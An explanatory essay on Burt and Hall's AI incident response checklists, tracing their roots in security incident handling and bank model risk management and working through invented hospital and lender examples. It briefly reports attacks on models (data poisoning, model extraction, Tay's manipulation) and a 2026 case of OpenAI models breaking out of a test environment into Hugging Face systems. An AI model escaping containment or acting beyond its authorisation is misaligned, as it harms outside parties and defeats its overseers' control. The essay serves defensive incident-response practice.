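# Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall on AI Incident Response

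## The authors and the two practices they combined

AI incident response is the planned work of detecting, limiting, repairing and learning from the harm that an AI system does or could do. Sometimes an attacker causes the harm, for instance by feeding a model false data, but a system that nobody has tampered with can also do harm, as when a medical model misses tumors. Companies have long kept written plans for attacks on their computers, but in 2020 many were running AI without a similar plan for it. That year the lawyer Andrew Burt and the data scientist Patrick Hall, co-founders of a small law firm called bnh.ai, published the article *What to Do When AI Fails* with the technology publisher O'Reilly, along with a free set of checklists.

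Burt and Hall borrowed most of their plan from cybersecurity and banking. Cybersecurity supplied the sequence of steps a team follows after something goes wrong. Banking supplied model risk management (MRM), the practice of documenting, testing, independently reviewing and monitoring the models a bank relies on. Burt and Hall combined the two and argued that neither is enough alone. The US standards agency rewrote its guide in 2025 and the bank regulators replaced theirs in 2026. These were the two official documents Burt and Hall relied on most, so their argument must also hold under the new versions.

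### A lawyer and a data scientist

Burt came to AI from security. He had advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division on policy and was lead author of the bureau's report on the 2014 data breach at Sony. He had also qualified as an incident handler, he told the podcast Practical AI in September 2020, and so knew the standard textbooks. Hall started in machine learning at SAS Institute, a long-established analytics software company, and then led work on responsible machine learning at the start-up H2O.ai. At SAS he became convinced that there was a right way to do this work and that it was decades old. This partly explains why the pair drew on bank guidance from 2011 rather than one of the many new ethics frameworks, which Burt thought lacked any means of enforcement.

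Burt and Hall's firm opened in Washington at the end of March 2020. They expected to do preventive work, but Burt said on the podcast that clients often called only after something bad had happened, and the checklists grew out of those calls.

The O'Reilly article dates from the early months of the pandemic. Heires (2020) reported in *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry* that the checklists were publicly available on GitHub by July 31. Hall and Burt presented them to security professionals in an undated article in *Cyber Defense Magazine*. In 2023 Hall published the book *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* with James Curtis and Parul Pandey.

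The firm later took the name Luminos.Law. ZwillGen, an older technology law firm, announced in January 2025 that it had bought Luminos.Law; the deal had closed on December 31, according to Andrews, in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*. Burt by then had a separate software company, LuminosAI. Burt (2026) announced a joint product with ZwillGen in March 2026, in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*. It bundles incident response plans with AI policies, vendor screening and documentation. Burt and Hall were selling help with the problem they described, and Burt still is. Much of their evidence is experience with clients they do not name.

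### The borrowed steps: incident response

The plan has a checklist for each of six stages: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. A team gets ready, recognizes that something is wrong, stops the damage from spreading, removes the cause, brings the system back, and works out what it should have done better. SANS, a security training organization, teaches the same stages to incident handlers.

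The checklists' *List of References* (2020) includes a SANS checklist and the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Burt and Hall recommended the NIST guide as a starting point but warned that NIST had not written it for AI. The edition they used, Revision 2 of August 2012, has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. SANS covers the same work but treats containment, eradication and recovery as three separate phases.

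NIST replaced that edition in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the guidance completely because incidents had changed. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat response as a separate cycle with its own staff. Now incidents are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new edition spreads its advice across the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The new edition also no longer describes how to carry out each task, because the details change too often for a fixed document.

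A firm holding the 2020 checklists can still use their phases, since Nelson and colleagues map the old four onto the new functions and tell organizations to use whichever life cycle suits them best. Placing "lessons learned" at the very end is more dated, because they want teams to share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to finish. A reader who follows the O'Reilly article's pointer to NIST today will find risk management recommendations instead of the incident handling manual Burt and Hall had in mind. The new edition also recommends that people making decisions in an incident weigh security alongside the organization's other risks, including AI.

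### The borrowed discipline: model risk management

The main source for the banking half is guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued in April 2011. Hall called the guidance, which the Fed numbered SR 11-7, "a masterful treatise". In *Cyber Defense Magazine*, he and Burt told any reader who used AI and did not know SR 11-7 to stop reading their article and read it instead.

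The guidance covers how banks should build, use and validate models, and how they should govern that work. Hall and Burt summarize it as testing, inventories, documentation and careful monitoring after launch. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can find a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, so it fails when a reviewer's bonus depends on the launch, when the reviewer cannot follow the mathematics, or when the business can ignore the reviewer.

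SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Effective challenge is still there, now in terms of expertise, independence and organizational standing. The reach is much smaller:

- The regulators expect the text to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The FDIC, in its version of the 2011 guidance, had set the line at $1 billion, with exceptions for smaller banks that made heavy or risky use of models.
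- A bank that does not follow the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices.
- Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) are outside it, on the ground that they are new and changing fast.

Older statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered, so the advice to learn from bank guidance still holds for the AI that Burt and Hall mostly wrote about, which scores applicants or classifies images. The current text does not cover chatbots. In its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A retailer or a hospital can still use the 2011 text as a manual, since it was never binding on them.

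### Three differences, and a concession

Why should AI need a plan of its own at all? Burt and Hall give three reasons.

The first is model decay. A model learns patterns from past data, so its accuracy falls as the world changes, even if engineers maintain the code perfectly. The chance of an incident therefore often rises with time. Burt and Hall were writing as the pandemic made much historical data a poor guide to the present. Systems that keep updating themselves can counter decay, but the authors cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as evidence that such systems can be even riskier.

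The second reason for a response plan is complexity. An AI system can have millions or billions of parameters and combine thousands of inputs in a single decision, which makes it hard to debug and hard to tell whether someone has manipulated it. The O'Reilly article puts the gap between AI and traditional software at "a near-exponential level" but gives no measurement to support this. Hall's own examples also weaken the argument from complexity. Asked on the podcast about systems that leave people no way to appeal, Hall named two major incidents, COMPAS, a risk score used in US pretrial and parole decisions, and the algorithm that adjusted the grades of hundreds of thousands of British school-leavers in 2020. Hall said that in both cases the operators seemed to have tested the algorithm well and understood it, and that the process around it failed. A response plan should cover failures like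 these, but for reasons other than complexity.

The third reason is the most important. Machine learning is probabilistic, so a model will be wrong some of the time however well its makers build it. Unlike bugs in ordinary software, some rate of error is part of the design, and the firm has to decide how much error, and of what kind, it can tolerate. If that is right, the firm still needs a plan for after launch, however careful it was beforehand.

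Burt and Hall grant that all three problems may exist in other large software systems and argue only that AI makes them worse. In *Cyber Defense Magazine* they go further, writing that AI "is still just software", subject to the same bugs and attacks, and that a response plan for it can often build on plans the firm already has. Hall complained on the podcast that data scientists are excused from basic quality checks that other programmers take for granted, which would mean that some problems that seem peculiar to AI come from ordinary neglect.

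Recent guidance supports this concession. Security vendor RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) also advises firms facing problems with chatbots and agents to keep their NIST-based playbooks and add to them. It describes a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI that adapts each NIST phase to AI without replacing any.

In the O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall also say that incidents in standard software generally require an attacker, while incidents in AI do not. This contrast is fair for security incidents, but not for software incidents in general. Nelson and colleagues define a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates law or security policy. All their examples involve an attacker. But the people who keep computer services running use the word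 "incident" more broadly. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a reduction in its quality. A failed disk or a botched update qualifies. Nelson and colleagues also recognize adverse events "regardless of cause", including power failures, but limit their guide to those that concern security.

Software teams were responding to incidents that involved no attacker long before 2020. Visibility would have been a better contrast, because users notice within minutes when a service goes down, whereas a model can give bad answers for months while remaining fast and available.

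### Why neither practice was enough

Burt and Hall argue against relying on security plans because those plans can miss this kind of invisible failure. Burt told Practical AI that early on, the two compared the textbooks he had trained on with what was happening to their clients. One client was a Fortune 100 company whose board and chief executive had become involved. A responder could have completed every traditional step without learning that anything was wrong with the AI. A model that discriminates can pass all the standard checks, which cover the system's availability, integrity and confidentiality, and whether the firm is using data in line with its privacy policies.

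The federal definition of an incident includes violations of law, and so covers illegal discrimination. But the definition helps only if somebody on the response team tests for discrimination, and the questions Burt lists give no one a reason to. Security plans can also miss attacks, which they are supposed to be good at catching. Hall and Burt point out that an attacker may not need to break in or carry files out. The only sign may be unusually heavy use of the interface through which customers query the model. An insider can alter the training data, or malicious code can arrive inside a component from another company.

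Burt and Hall object that MRM makes failures less likely but, as they found it in 2020, included no exact steps for responding to an incident and typically left out security and privacy. It is also expensive. Banks have the people, time and technology for several layers of review, but a start-up under pressure to ship does not. Burt and Hall present incident response as the affordable option for such firms, one that lets them move quickly with limited resources.

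This is the weakest step in the argument. The preparation that the O'Reilly article recommends includes an up-to-date inventory of all AI systems, monitoring of every one, and thorough documentation, which together make up much of MRM. A small company that skips this work will have a response plan but no records for its responders to use, so the plan is cheap only for a firm that has already done a lighter version of what banks do. Burt said that preparing costs little and responding costs a huge amount, but he gave no figures.

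Regulators have since begun to fill the gap in MRM. Under the April 2026 guidance, a good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to issues before and after a bank approves a model, but the guidance does not describe those procedures. The OCC went further on November 4, 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its bank examiners that takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI in general. It deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. One of its six pillars is resilience, meaning a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate AI failures while critical business continues (OCC, 2026).

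For the more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). These steps are close to the SANS sequence, and they appear in the same document as model risk management, much as they did in the bnh.ai checklists six years earlier. The framework contains no enforceable requirements, so a bank without these arrangements is not in breach of it.

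## What counts as an AI incident and how serious it is

A response plan takes effect only when somebody decides that an incident has happened. In the O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall define an AI incident as anything a model does that could cause harm, "expected or not". By this definition, an incident can occur without an attacker or any actual harm. Examples include leaking personal data and getting important predictions wrong.

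In a footnote, Burt and Hall say their definition is aligned with the one in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that Miles Brundage and many other AI researchers had just published on how developers can back up claims about their systems. The report describes incidents as "undesired or unexpected behavior" by an AI system that "causes or could cause harm". Both definitions include near misses, but they differ on behavior that the operator both expects and wants. If a landlord's pricing model raises rents exactly as the landlord intended, that is not an incident under the report's definition, but it is under Burt and Hall's if it could harm the tenants. A law firm has good reason to prefer the wider definition, because a company can break the law with a system that works as the company intended.

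The definitions also serve different purposes. Brundage and his co-authors wanted developers to publish case studies of incidents, since companies mostly report good news and whoever publishes a failure bears the embarrassment alone. A loose definition does little harm for that purpose, but it does more when people use it to decide whether to call out a response team.

*Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the first chapter of Hall's 2023 O'Reilly book *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, defines an incident even more loosely, as any outcome of the system that could cause harm. Referring to the system's outcomes instead of the model's behavior is an improvement because it covers cases like the British school grades, where Hall blamed the process around the algorithm.

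### Attacks, failures and abuses

Burt and Hall divided incidents into attacks and failures. In an attack, someone deliberately manipulates an AI system or steals from it. Their checklist for the identification stage lists 14 kinds of attack, including data poisoning (planting false examples in the training data), model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly) and membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data).

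Failures come from accident, negligence or outside circumstances nobody could foresee. Some failures on the checklist are technical, such as data drift, or feedback loops in which a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Others are human lapses, such as staff silencing monitoring alerts, using data without authorization, or giving customers no way to appeal.

The 2023 chapter adds abuses, in which people use AI for harmful ends without attacking any AI system. Hall and his co-authors mention hackers who use AI to make ordinary attacks more efficient and authoritarian governments that use it for ethnic profiling. The 2020 checklist had no clear place for misuse, and put "off-label" use under failures and deepfakes under attacks.

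Recent cases justify the extra class. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, includes the case of a former California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The system worked, and nobody had hacked it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of them, political influence operations for 25 and synthetic sexual imagery for 12, or 43 percent in total. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Abuses also fit awkwardly into a plan written for the firm that runs the model, because the affected company may run no AI at all, for example when its chief executive appears in a deepfake.

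One event can belong to more than one class. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it. Users quickly found that they could teach it to repeat racist and sexual material. The designers had prepared stock answers on some sensitive topics, but these were not enough, and Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. Hall and his co-authors classify the poisoning as an attack on the system's integrity and the result as algorithmic discrimination, which they list among failures. A responder who classifies the event only as an attack would look for the culprits and might never ask why Microsoft let a public chatbot learn from strangers without a filter.

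Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, asked in a short response to the O'Reilly article how Tay could be an incident when it was performing as designed. Burt and Hall count behavior that could do harm as an incident, "expected or not," so Tay qualifies even if it behaved as designed.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to fit into these classes. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats this as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". For OpenAI this was a failure, since nobody had manipulated its models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion, but an intrusion by an AI system is different from an attack on one. It was not an abuse either,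 because no person intended the harm.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that complex systems make practically inevitable. Burt and Hall see AI failures in much the same way. Their checklist still needs a line for agents, because the right label for an incident depends on which company fills it in. The victim may also have to respond before it knows whether a person sent the agent.

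### Is every mistake an incident?

Read literally, the 2020 definition counts every wrong prediction that matters to somebody as an incident. A model that analyzes 10,000 medical scans a month with a 2 percent error rate would produce 200 incidents a month while performing as its makers expect.

Burt and Hall do not always use the word this way. In the same article they write that a well-prepared firm may face only "a manageable deviation in model behavior" instead of "a full-blown incident", which suggests that a well-handled deviation is not an incident. In *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Hall and Burt call a failure or attack that spins out of control a "major AI incident". In the 2023 chapter, each organization defines an incident for itself as part of its preparation.

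They anticipated this objection and replied that no security effort can stop every incident, so an organization has to accept that incidents will occur, perhaps many of them, and decide when and how to respond. The definition is meant to make people notice incidents, and they then judge severity separately to decide what to do next.

This answer works better than a narrower definition that counts only departures from a model's normal error rate. The O'Reilly article describes a real tumor-detection model that performed well overall but "consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer subtype". Missing those cancers is normal behavior for that model, so the narrower definition would exclude it, even though a firm needs to be able to call it an incident. But Burt and Hall set no threshold, so one firm could record 200 incidents a month and another none, even with the same model and the same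 checklists.

Other definitions are tied more closely to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events in which an AI system has harmed people, property or the environment or has infringed human rights, according to the definition quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). It uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event". AIAAIC, another public collection, looks for sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies or crises that become public.

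The EU AI Act has the highest bar. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose the model misses a tumor and a radiologist catches it the same afternoon. Burt and Hall would call that an incident. It would also count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, where it would be classed as a near harm. It is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and it is not a serious incident under the EU AI Act. If nobody catches the tumor and the patient dies because of the delay, the case meets all four definitions of an incident, including the Act's definition of a serious one.

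The OECD's separate terms, "incident" and "hazard", are clearer than Burt and Hall's single term, and a firm could easily adopt them in its own records. The firm would still need another way to decide what to handle first. A model that has started to misread thousands of scans is only a hazard if nobody has acted on its readings yet, but it needs attention sooner than a single error from last year that will cause no further harm.

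### How many incidents are there?

The number of incidents also depends on the definition. Burt and Hall cite "at least 1,200 reports of AI incidents" in public and research databases as a reason to start planning. A report is typically a news article, and several reports often describe the same event. In July 2020, Burt told Heires that the database of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, contained 1,000 "incidents." But according to the AI Incident Database, which grew out of that project, its initial collection contained "more than 1,000 incident reports" and was intentionally broad. Burt's figure was almost certainly a count of reports too.

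On September 21, 2026, the latest incident on the database's front page was number 1697 and the latest report was number 7977. These serial numbers may not match the exact totals, but they suggest between four and five reports per incident. If the ratio was similar in 2020, the 1,200 reports covered about 250 incidents.

The OECD monitor, which collects cases from news coverage, listed about 17,629 in September 2026, ten times as many, but it counts hazards as well as incidents.

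Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. Some of that growth reflects the effort put into finding incidents. Atherton found a cluster of cases in Kosovo by working backward through local coverage that foreign media had ignored. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. None of these figures is a failure rate, which would require knowing how many AI systems are in use and how often they make decisions. The figures do support Burt and Hall's modest claim that AI failures are common enough to plan for, and the corrected figure of 250 would have supported it too.

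### Grading by preparedness and materiality

Burt and Hall use two measures to decide how strongly to respond to an incident. One is preparedness, or how far the organization has anticipated and reduced the harm in advance. Preparedness is higher if users can appeal decisions, operators can flag odd results, someone monitors and audits the model, and a backup exists for when the model is wrong. A prepared firm may need only a minimal response, while an unprepared one must first spend time and money finding out what went wrong.

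Materiality, a concept from model risk management, is the impact of a model error multiplied by its probability. Burt and Hall add factors that raise it, such as danger to third parties, legal liability, damage to reputation, and sensitive data on health, ethnicity or finances. They offer no scale for any of these factors.

They illustrate both measures with the tumor model but give no numbers, so the figures here are invented. A hospital's model reads 10,000 scans a month. Of the patients scanned, 100 have a malignant tumor, and the model misses 20 of them. Each undiagnosed tumor costs $500,000, counting the harm to the patient and the hospital's liability. The hospital can rely on the model alone or have a radiologist read every scan as well.

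| Invented example, per month | Tumors the model misses | Misses the radiologist catches | Tumors left undiagnosed | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | $10 million |
| Radiologist catches 90% of misses | 20 | 18 | 2 | $1 million |
| Radiologist catches 50% of misses | 20 | 10 | 10 | $5 million |

The radiologist's review lowers the average impact of a model error, from $500,000 to $50,000 if the radiologist catches 90 percent of the misses. It doesn't change the probability of a model error, which is still 20 percent for each patient with a tumor. The last row is there because 90 percent may be optimistic. A radiologist who sees the model's answer first may defer to it, and a rare subtype that the model misses may be hard for people to detect as well.

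Burt and Hall use this safeguard under both headings. They give follow-up reviews by a radiologist as an example of preparedness, and using the model as one of several overlapping diagnostic tools as an example of lower materiality. They do not explain how to combine the two measures. Suppose the hospital multiplies materiality by 3 when preparedness is poor and by 1 when it is good. The model alone then scores 30, and the model with a good second reader scores 1. The radiologist cut the expected loss to a tenth, but the score fell to a thirtieth because the hospital counted the same safeguard twice.

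One simple fix is to estimate materiality as if the firm had no safeguards, then subtract their effect. Risk managers call this going from inherent to residual risk. Another is to include the safeguards in materiality and use preparedness only for other things, such as whether anyone knows how to switch the model off.

Probability also becomes less useful once an incident has begun. Before launch, 20 percent is a forecast that helps a bank or hospital decide which models need the most testing. The 2023 chapter uses materiality mainly in this way. Once the hospital learns that it has sent 20 patients home with undiagnosed tumors, the probability of those errors is 1. The team still doesn't know how many more patients the model has misread, whether it is still misreading them, or how many can come back in time for treatment. Burt and Hall use the same formula in both situations. During an incident,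 a firm would do better to estimate how far the harm has spread and how much of it is still preventable.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* leaves out probability. It rates each case in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, from physical injury to psychological harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings based on published reports. The ratings are useful for comparing past events, but they would give poor warning of future harm. If a diagnostic model missed a tumor and the radiologist caught it, the case would probably rate as negligible physical harm, even if the model were about to miss the next 20.

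### The Hand rule

The idea that an incident's seriousness depends partly on the firm's precautions has a precedent in law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent when the barge broke loose with nobody aboard. Under Hand's rule, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. P × L is almost the same as materiality.

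Suppose the second reading in the invented hospital costs $30 a scan, or $300,000 a month. If the radiologist catches 90 percent of the misses, the second reading prevents $9 million in expected losses. A hospital that goes without it fails Hand's test by a wide margin. The test is harder to apply when nobody can estimate P in advance, as often happens with AI errors.

Hall and his co-authors use the rule to help judge how severe an incident is. They write that an incident is more severe when it causes greater losses and less severe when its operators have taken more care to reduce them. They count a rehearsed response plan as part of that care, since it may stop an incident before it becomes expensive.

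Grading incidents by Hand's rule is a reasonable guide to a company's legal exposure but a poor measure of harm, because the rule determines who is at fault, not how badly anyone is hurt. If two hospitals miss the same cancer, the careful hospital's patient is just as ill as the other's. A firm that gives an incident a lower grade because it was careful could respond too slowly to the people who need help most. It should grade the harm first and leave the question of fault to its lawyers.

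### Zillow

Hall and his co-authors examine one case at length, relying largely on Bloomberg's reporting. In 2018 the real estate company Zillow began buying homes to resell at a profit. At first, local agents priced each property, and Zillow combined their figures with those of its pricing algorithm, the Zestimate. A team of experts then vetted every offer. Zillow soon phased these people out to "get offers out faster". According to Bloomberg's sources, it also told its pricing experts to stop questioning the algorithms.

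In early 2021 the Zestimate did not keep up with fast-rising prices, and Zillow reportedly stepped in to make its offers more attractive. It was soon buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter. Zillow increased its staff by 45 percent but still could not renovate and sell the homes fast enough. By October it was listing most of its homes at a loss, and that month it stopped making offers for the rest of the year. On November 2 it wrote down its inventory by more than $500 million and closed its home-buying business. It planned to lay off about 2,000 people, a quarter of the company.

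Zillow did the reverse of adding a radiologist when it removed the experts who had vetted every offer and might have caught a bad estimate before it cost anything. A bad estimate could now lead to a purchase, and the company was buying far more homes, so materiality rose while preparedness fell. Hall and his co-authors suggest that someone should have asked what it would cost to overpay by 2 percent for six months. At 10,000 homes a quarter and an assumed $350,000 a home, it would cost about $140 million.

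It is less clear how much of this the AI caused. Hall and his co-authors think that sidelining human review was "probably a factor", but they also describe many interwoven causes, including the pandemic, labor and supply shortages and an overheated market. They do not know what oversight Zillow had or whether its leaders understood the risk. Bloomberg reported that the algorithm was lagging behind the market when people decided to raise the offers, so part of the overpayment may have been a human choice. The case still meets the book's loose definition, which requires only that the system had a harmful outcome.

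Their cost estimate is harder to defend. Zillow's shares fell from about $120 in June 2021 to about $40 a year later, erasing more than $30 billion in market value, and the authors write that this "looks like a $30 billion AI incident". But they concede earlier in the chapter that the home-buying business cannot explain the whole fall, and technology shares in general were falling in early 2022. The write-down of more than $500 million is the firmer figure, although it also includes losses from the shortages and the market.

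## The response plan, phase by phase

On Practical AI, Burt described a hypothetical incident that a standard security plan would miss. A lender has used a credit model on a million people, and 20 percent of the decisions are discriminatory. Burt said the numbers he was seeing in practice were even higher. He had just mentioned reports that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, treated women worse than men. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

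Those three figures are Burt's, but everything else about the lender in this section is invented, including what it does in each phase. The lender receives 10,000 applications a day, half from men and half from women, so the million applications took 100 days. Men and women are equally likely to repay, but the model approves 70 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. At the men's rate, 350,000 women would have received a loan, but only 150,000 did. The difference is Burt's figure of 200,000, and it grows by 2,000 a day while the model runs.

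### Preparation

The first checklist, *Phase I* (2020), starts with a written plan that defines an AI incident, sets severity levels, assigns roles, and makes clear whether it stands alone or supplements the firm's security plan. The firm arranges for people to handle forensic, legal and press work, and confirms that responders have authority to act on every IT system. Burt told Heires that risk managers should be central to this because they can mediate between technologists and lawyers.

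Responders also need records, so the firm keeps an inventory of its models, with copies in offline storage. It documents each model in a standard form that records what normal operation looks like, whom to call, which regulations apply, how sensitive the data is, and what disconnecting the model would cost the business. Many teams don't even keep old versions of their models. Daniel Whitenack, a host of Practical AI, described people who overwrite the model file with every update. A lender that did this could not tell which version had rejected a particular applicant.

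Four technical capabilities complete the list: monitoring, a way for customers to appeal, a way for staff to override a decision, and a kill switch. Appeals can also reveal faults. If women were winning most of their appeals, the lender might find the fault in the first week instead of after 100 days.

Firms hesitate to disconnect a model, which is why the plan includes an estimate of what doing so would cost. Burt said on the podcast that they can take an extraordinarily long time to decide. But the estimate doesn't cover the consequences of leaving the model on. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advises building for each system a "containment decision tree" that also includes the consequences of doing nothing. For the lender, these are 2,000 wrongful refusals a day. If its documents record only the business it would lose by disconnecting the model, they give managers only a reason to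 leave it on.

Finally, the firm rehearses. In the 2023 O'Reilly chapter, Hall and his co-authors recommend a tabletop exercise, in which the people involved talk through a realistic incident. Their starter questions cover:

- who has the budget and the authority to respond
- whether the firm can take the system offline, who would do it, at what cost, and which upstream processes it would affect
- which regulators, police, law firms, insurers and public relations firms to call, and who calls them
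- who handles communication among responders and with customers

The question about going offline is the most useful because a firm can answer it by testing its kill switch, which may not work if nobody has ever used it.

### Identification

The tests in *Phase II* (2020) catch different faults, so the lender could run several and find nothing. Drift tests compare incoming data and predictions with an earlier baseline. This model has discriminated since launch, so nothing has drifted. Residual analysis compares predictions with outcomes. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but the women it approved repay more reliably than the model predicted, which is a clue.

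Disparate impact analysis compares outcomes between groups, and it reveals the problem immediately because the women's approval rate is 43% of the men's. But it can show only that the lender refused about 200,000 women too many, not which of the 350,000 refused women should have been approved. In real life, the gap alone would not prove discrimination, since men's and women's incomes and debts may differ. The lender also needs to know which applicants are women, but US law generally stops lenders from asking outside mortgage lending, so they may have to guess from first names.

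Sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how the score moves, shows that the score drops sharply for people with a short credit history in their own name. This points to a cause, because many of the women have household accounts in a husband's name.

The team then classifies the incident as a failure or an attack and notifies management over encrypted channels, telling only those who need to know. If the team suspects poisoned data, it can retrain the model with and without the suspect records to see whether those records make the model worse.

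None of this happens unless someone decides to look for problems. Burt said in 2020 that journalists or Twitter users often found the problem first. In 2024, after an interview with Burt, Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* reported that many companies still relied heavily on watching social media. Microsoft also warned, in 2026 guidance for responders, that firms without the right monitoring may first hear of an incident on social media.

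### Containment

Before any incident, the firm chooses between two procedures that Burt and Hall call "Watch and Learn" and "Disrupt and Disconnect", and decides when staff may depart from them. Both are old options in cybersecurity. Responders may watch an intruder for a while to learn what the intruder controls, because cutting one connection too early can alert the intruder while other connections stay open. Alternatively, they may cut the intruder off at once.

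*Phase III* (2020) begins with the team carrying out the chosen procedure. The team then works out how far the problem has spread. For an attack, it searches network traffic, files and logs. For a failure, it checks whether the model feeds other systems, compares the model's behavior with its documented purpose, and reads users' comments. It also breaks down the model's performance by group and examines cases near the cutoff between yes and no. At the lender, the team finds a second system that uses the same score to set credit limits.

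"Watch and Learn" is a poor choice for the lender. There is no intruder to alarm by acting too soon, and another 2,000 women lose out on a loan each day the lender watches. If engineers need to observe the model, they can let it keep scoring applications in the background while something else makes the decisions. Burt and Hall should have limited watching to attacks that are not hurting customers in the meantime.

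The next problem is what will make decisions in the model's place. Burt and Hall put shutting down a failed model and replacing it under eradication, the fourth phase. A firm that has chosen "Disrupt and Disconnect" can switch the model off sooner, but without a replacement it has a strong reason to delay. Hall and his co-authors kept this order in 2023. By 2024 Burt was stressing short-term containment options prepared in advance, such as changing the model's behavior, going back to an earlier version or disabling some functions. These are needed because diagnosis and repair can take weeks or months, according to Gradient Flow. At the lender, a six-week delay would mean 84,000 more wrongful refusals.

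Other organizations have moved in the same direction. *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts pausing the system and bringing in temporary alternatives under containment. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, wants every AI system to have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment. The later order is better, so a firm using the 2020 checklists should bring in the replacement earlier.

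Partial measures need care because they can turn a disparity in refusals into a disparity in delays. If the lender kept the automatic approvals and sent only the refusals to staff, 5,000 people would wait for a human decision each day, and 3,500 of them would be women.

Containment also includes a first estimate of losses. This part of the checklist is flawed because it classifies an incident's impact under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three headings that Burt said on the podcast would miss a discriminatory model. Discrimination appears only in the next step, the initial legal assessment, so a responder could fill in the impact section without recording that anyone had been denied a loan.

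### Eradication

*Phase IV* (2020) starts with collecting evidence. The team copies the memory of affected machines, removes their hard drives, and keeps the training data, the software and the records of network traffic. It computes a digital fingerprint of each file so that any later change can be detected, and logs who has handled each item.

For a failure, the team then shuts the system down. If the business cannot do without the system, the team temporarily replaces it with fixed rules, human staff, a trusted benchmark model or a trusted earlier model. The team tests the replacement for accuracy and for the problem that caused the incident, a step that is very important but easy to skip. The lender's previous model used the same credit history input and fails the same test, and its staff can handle only 1,000 applications a day. The lender therefore approves clear cases using simple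 rules on income, debt and missed payments, sends staff as many doubtful cases as they can handle, and tells the remaining applicants to expect a delay. Meanwhile, its data scientists retrain the model without the input that caused the problem.

Attacks need different measures: making users log in to the model, limiting how fast they can query it, rejecting impossible or duplicate inputs, and closing the routes by which data left.

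The evidence steps depend on the firm owning the machines. If the lender rents its model from a vendor, it has no drives to seize, no memory to copy and probably no offline backup of the model, so it has only its own logs and whatever the vendor will hand over. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends recording each prompt and response, the model version, any documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. It also recommends that contracts define who does what in an incident. Firms have to arrange this in advance.

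Logs matter even more for generative models because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to reconstruct events mainly from logs instead of trying to make the system repeat them. It also warns that a commercial model's safety guardrails may prevent it from analyzing the attacker's prompts, so a response team should have another model available in an isolated environment.

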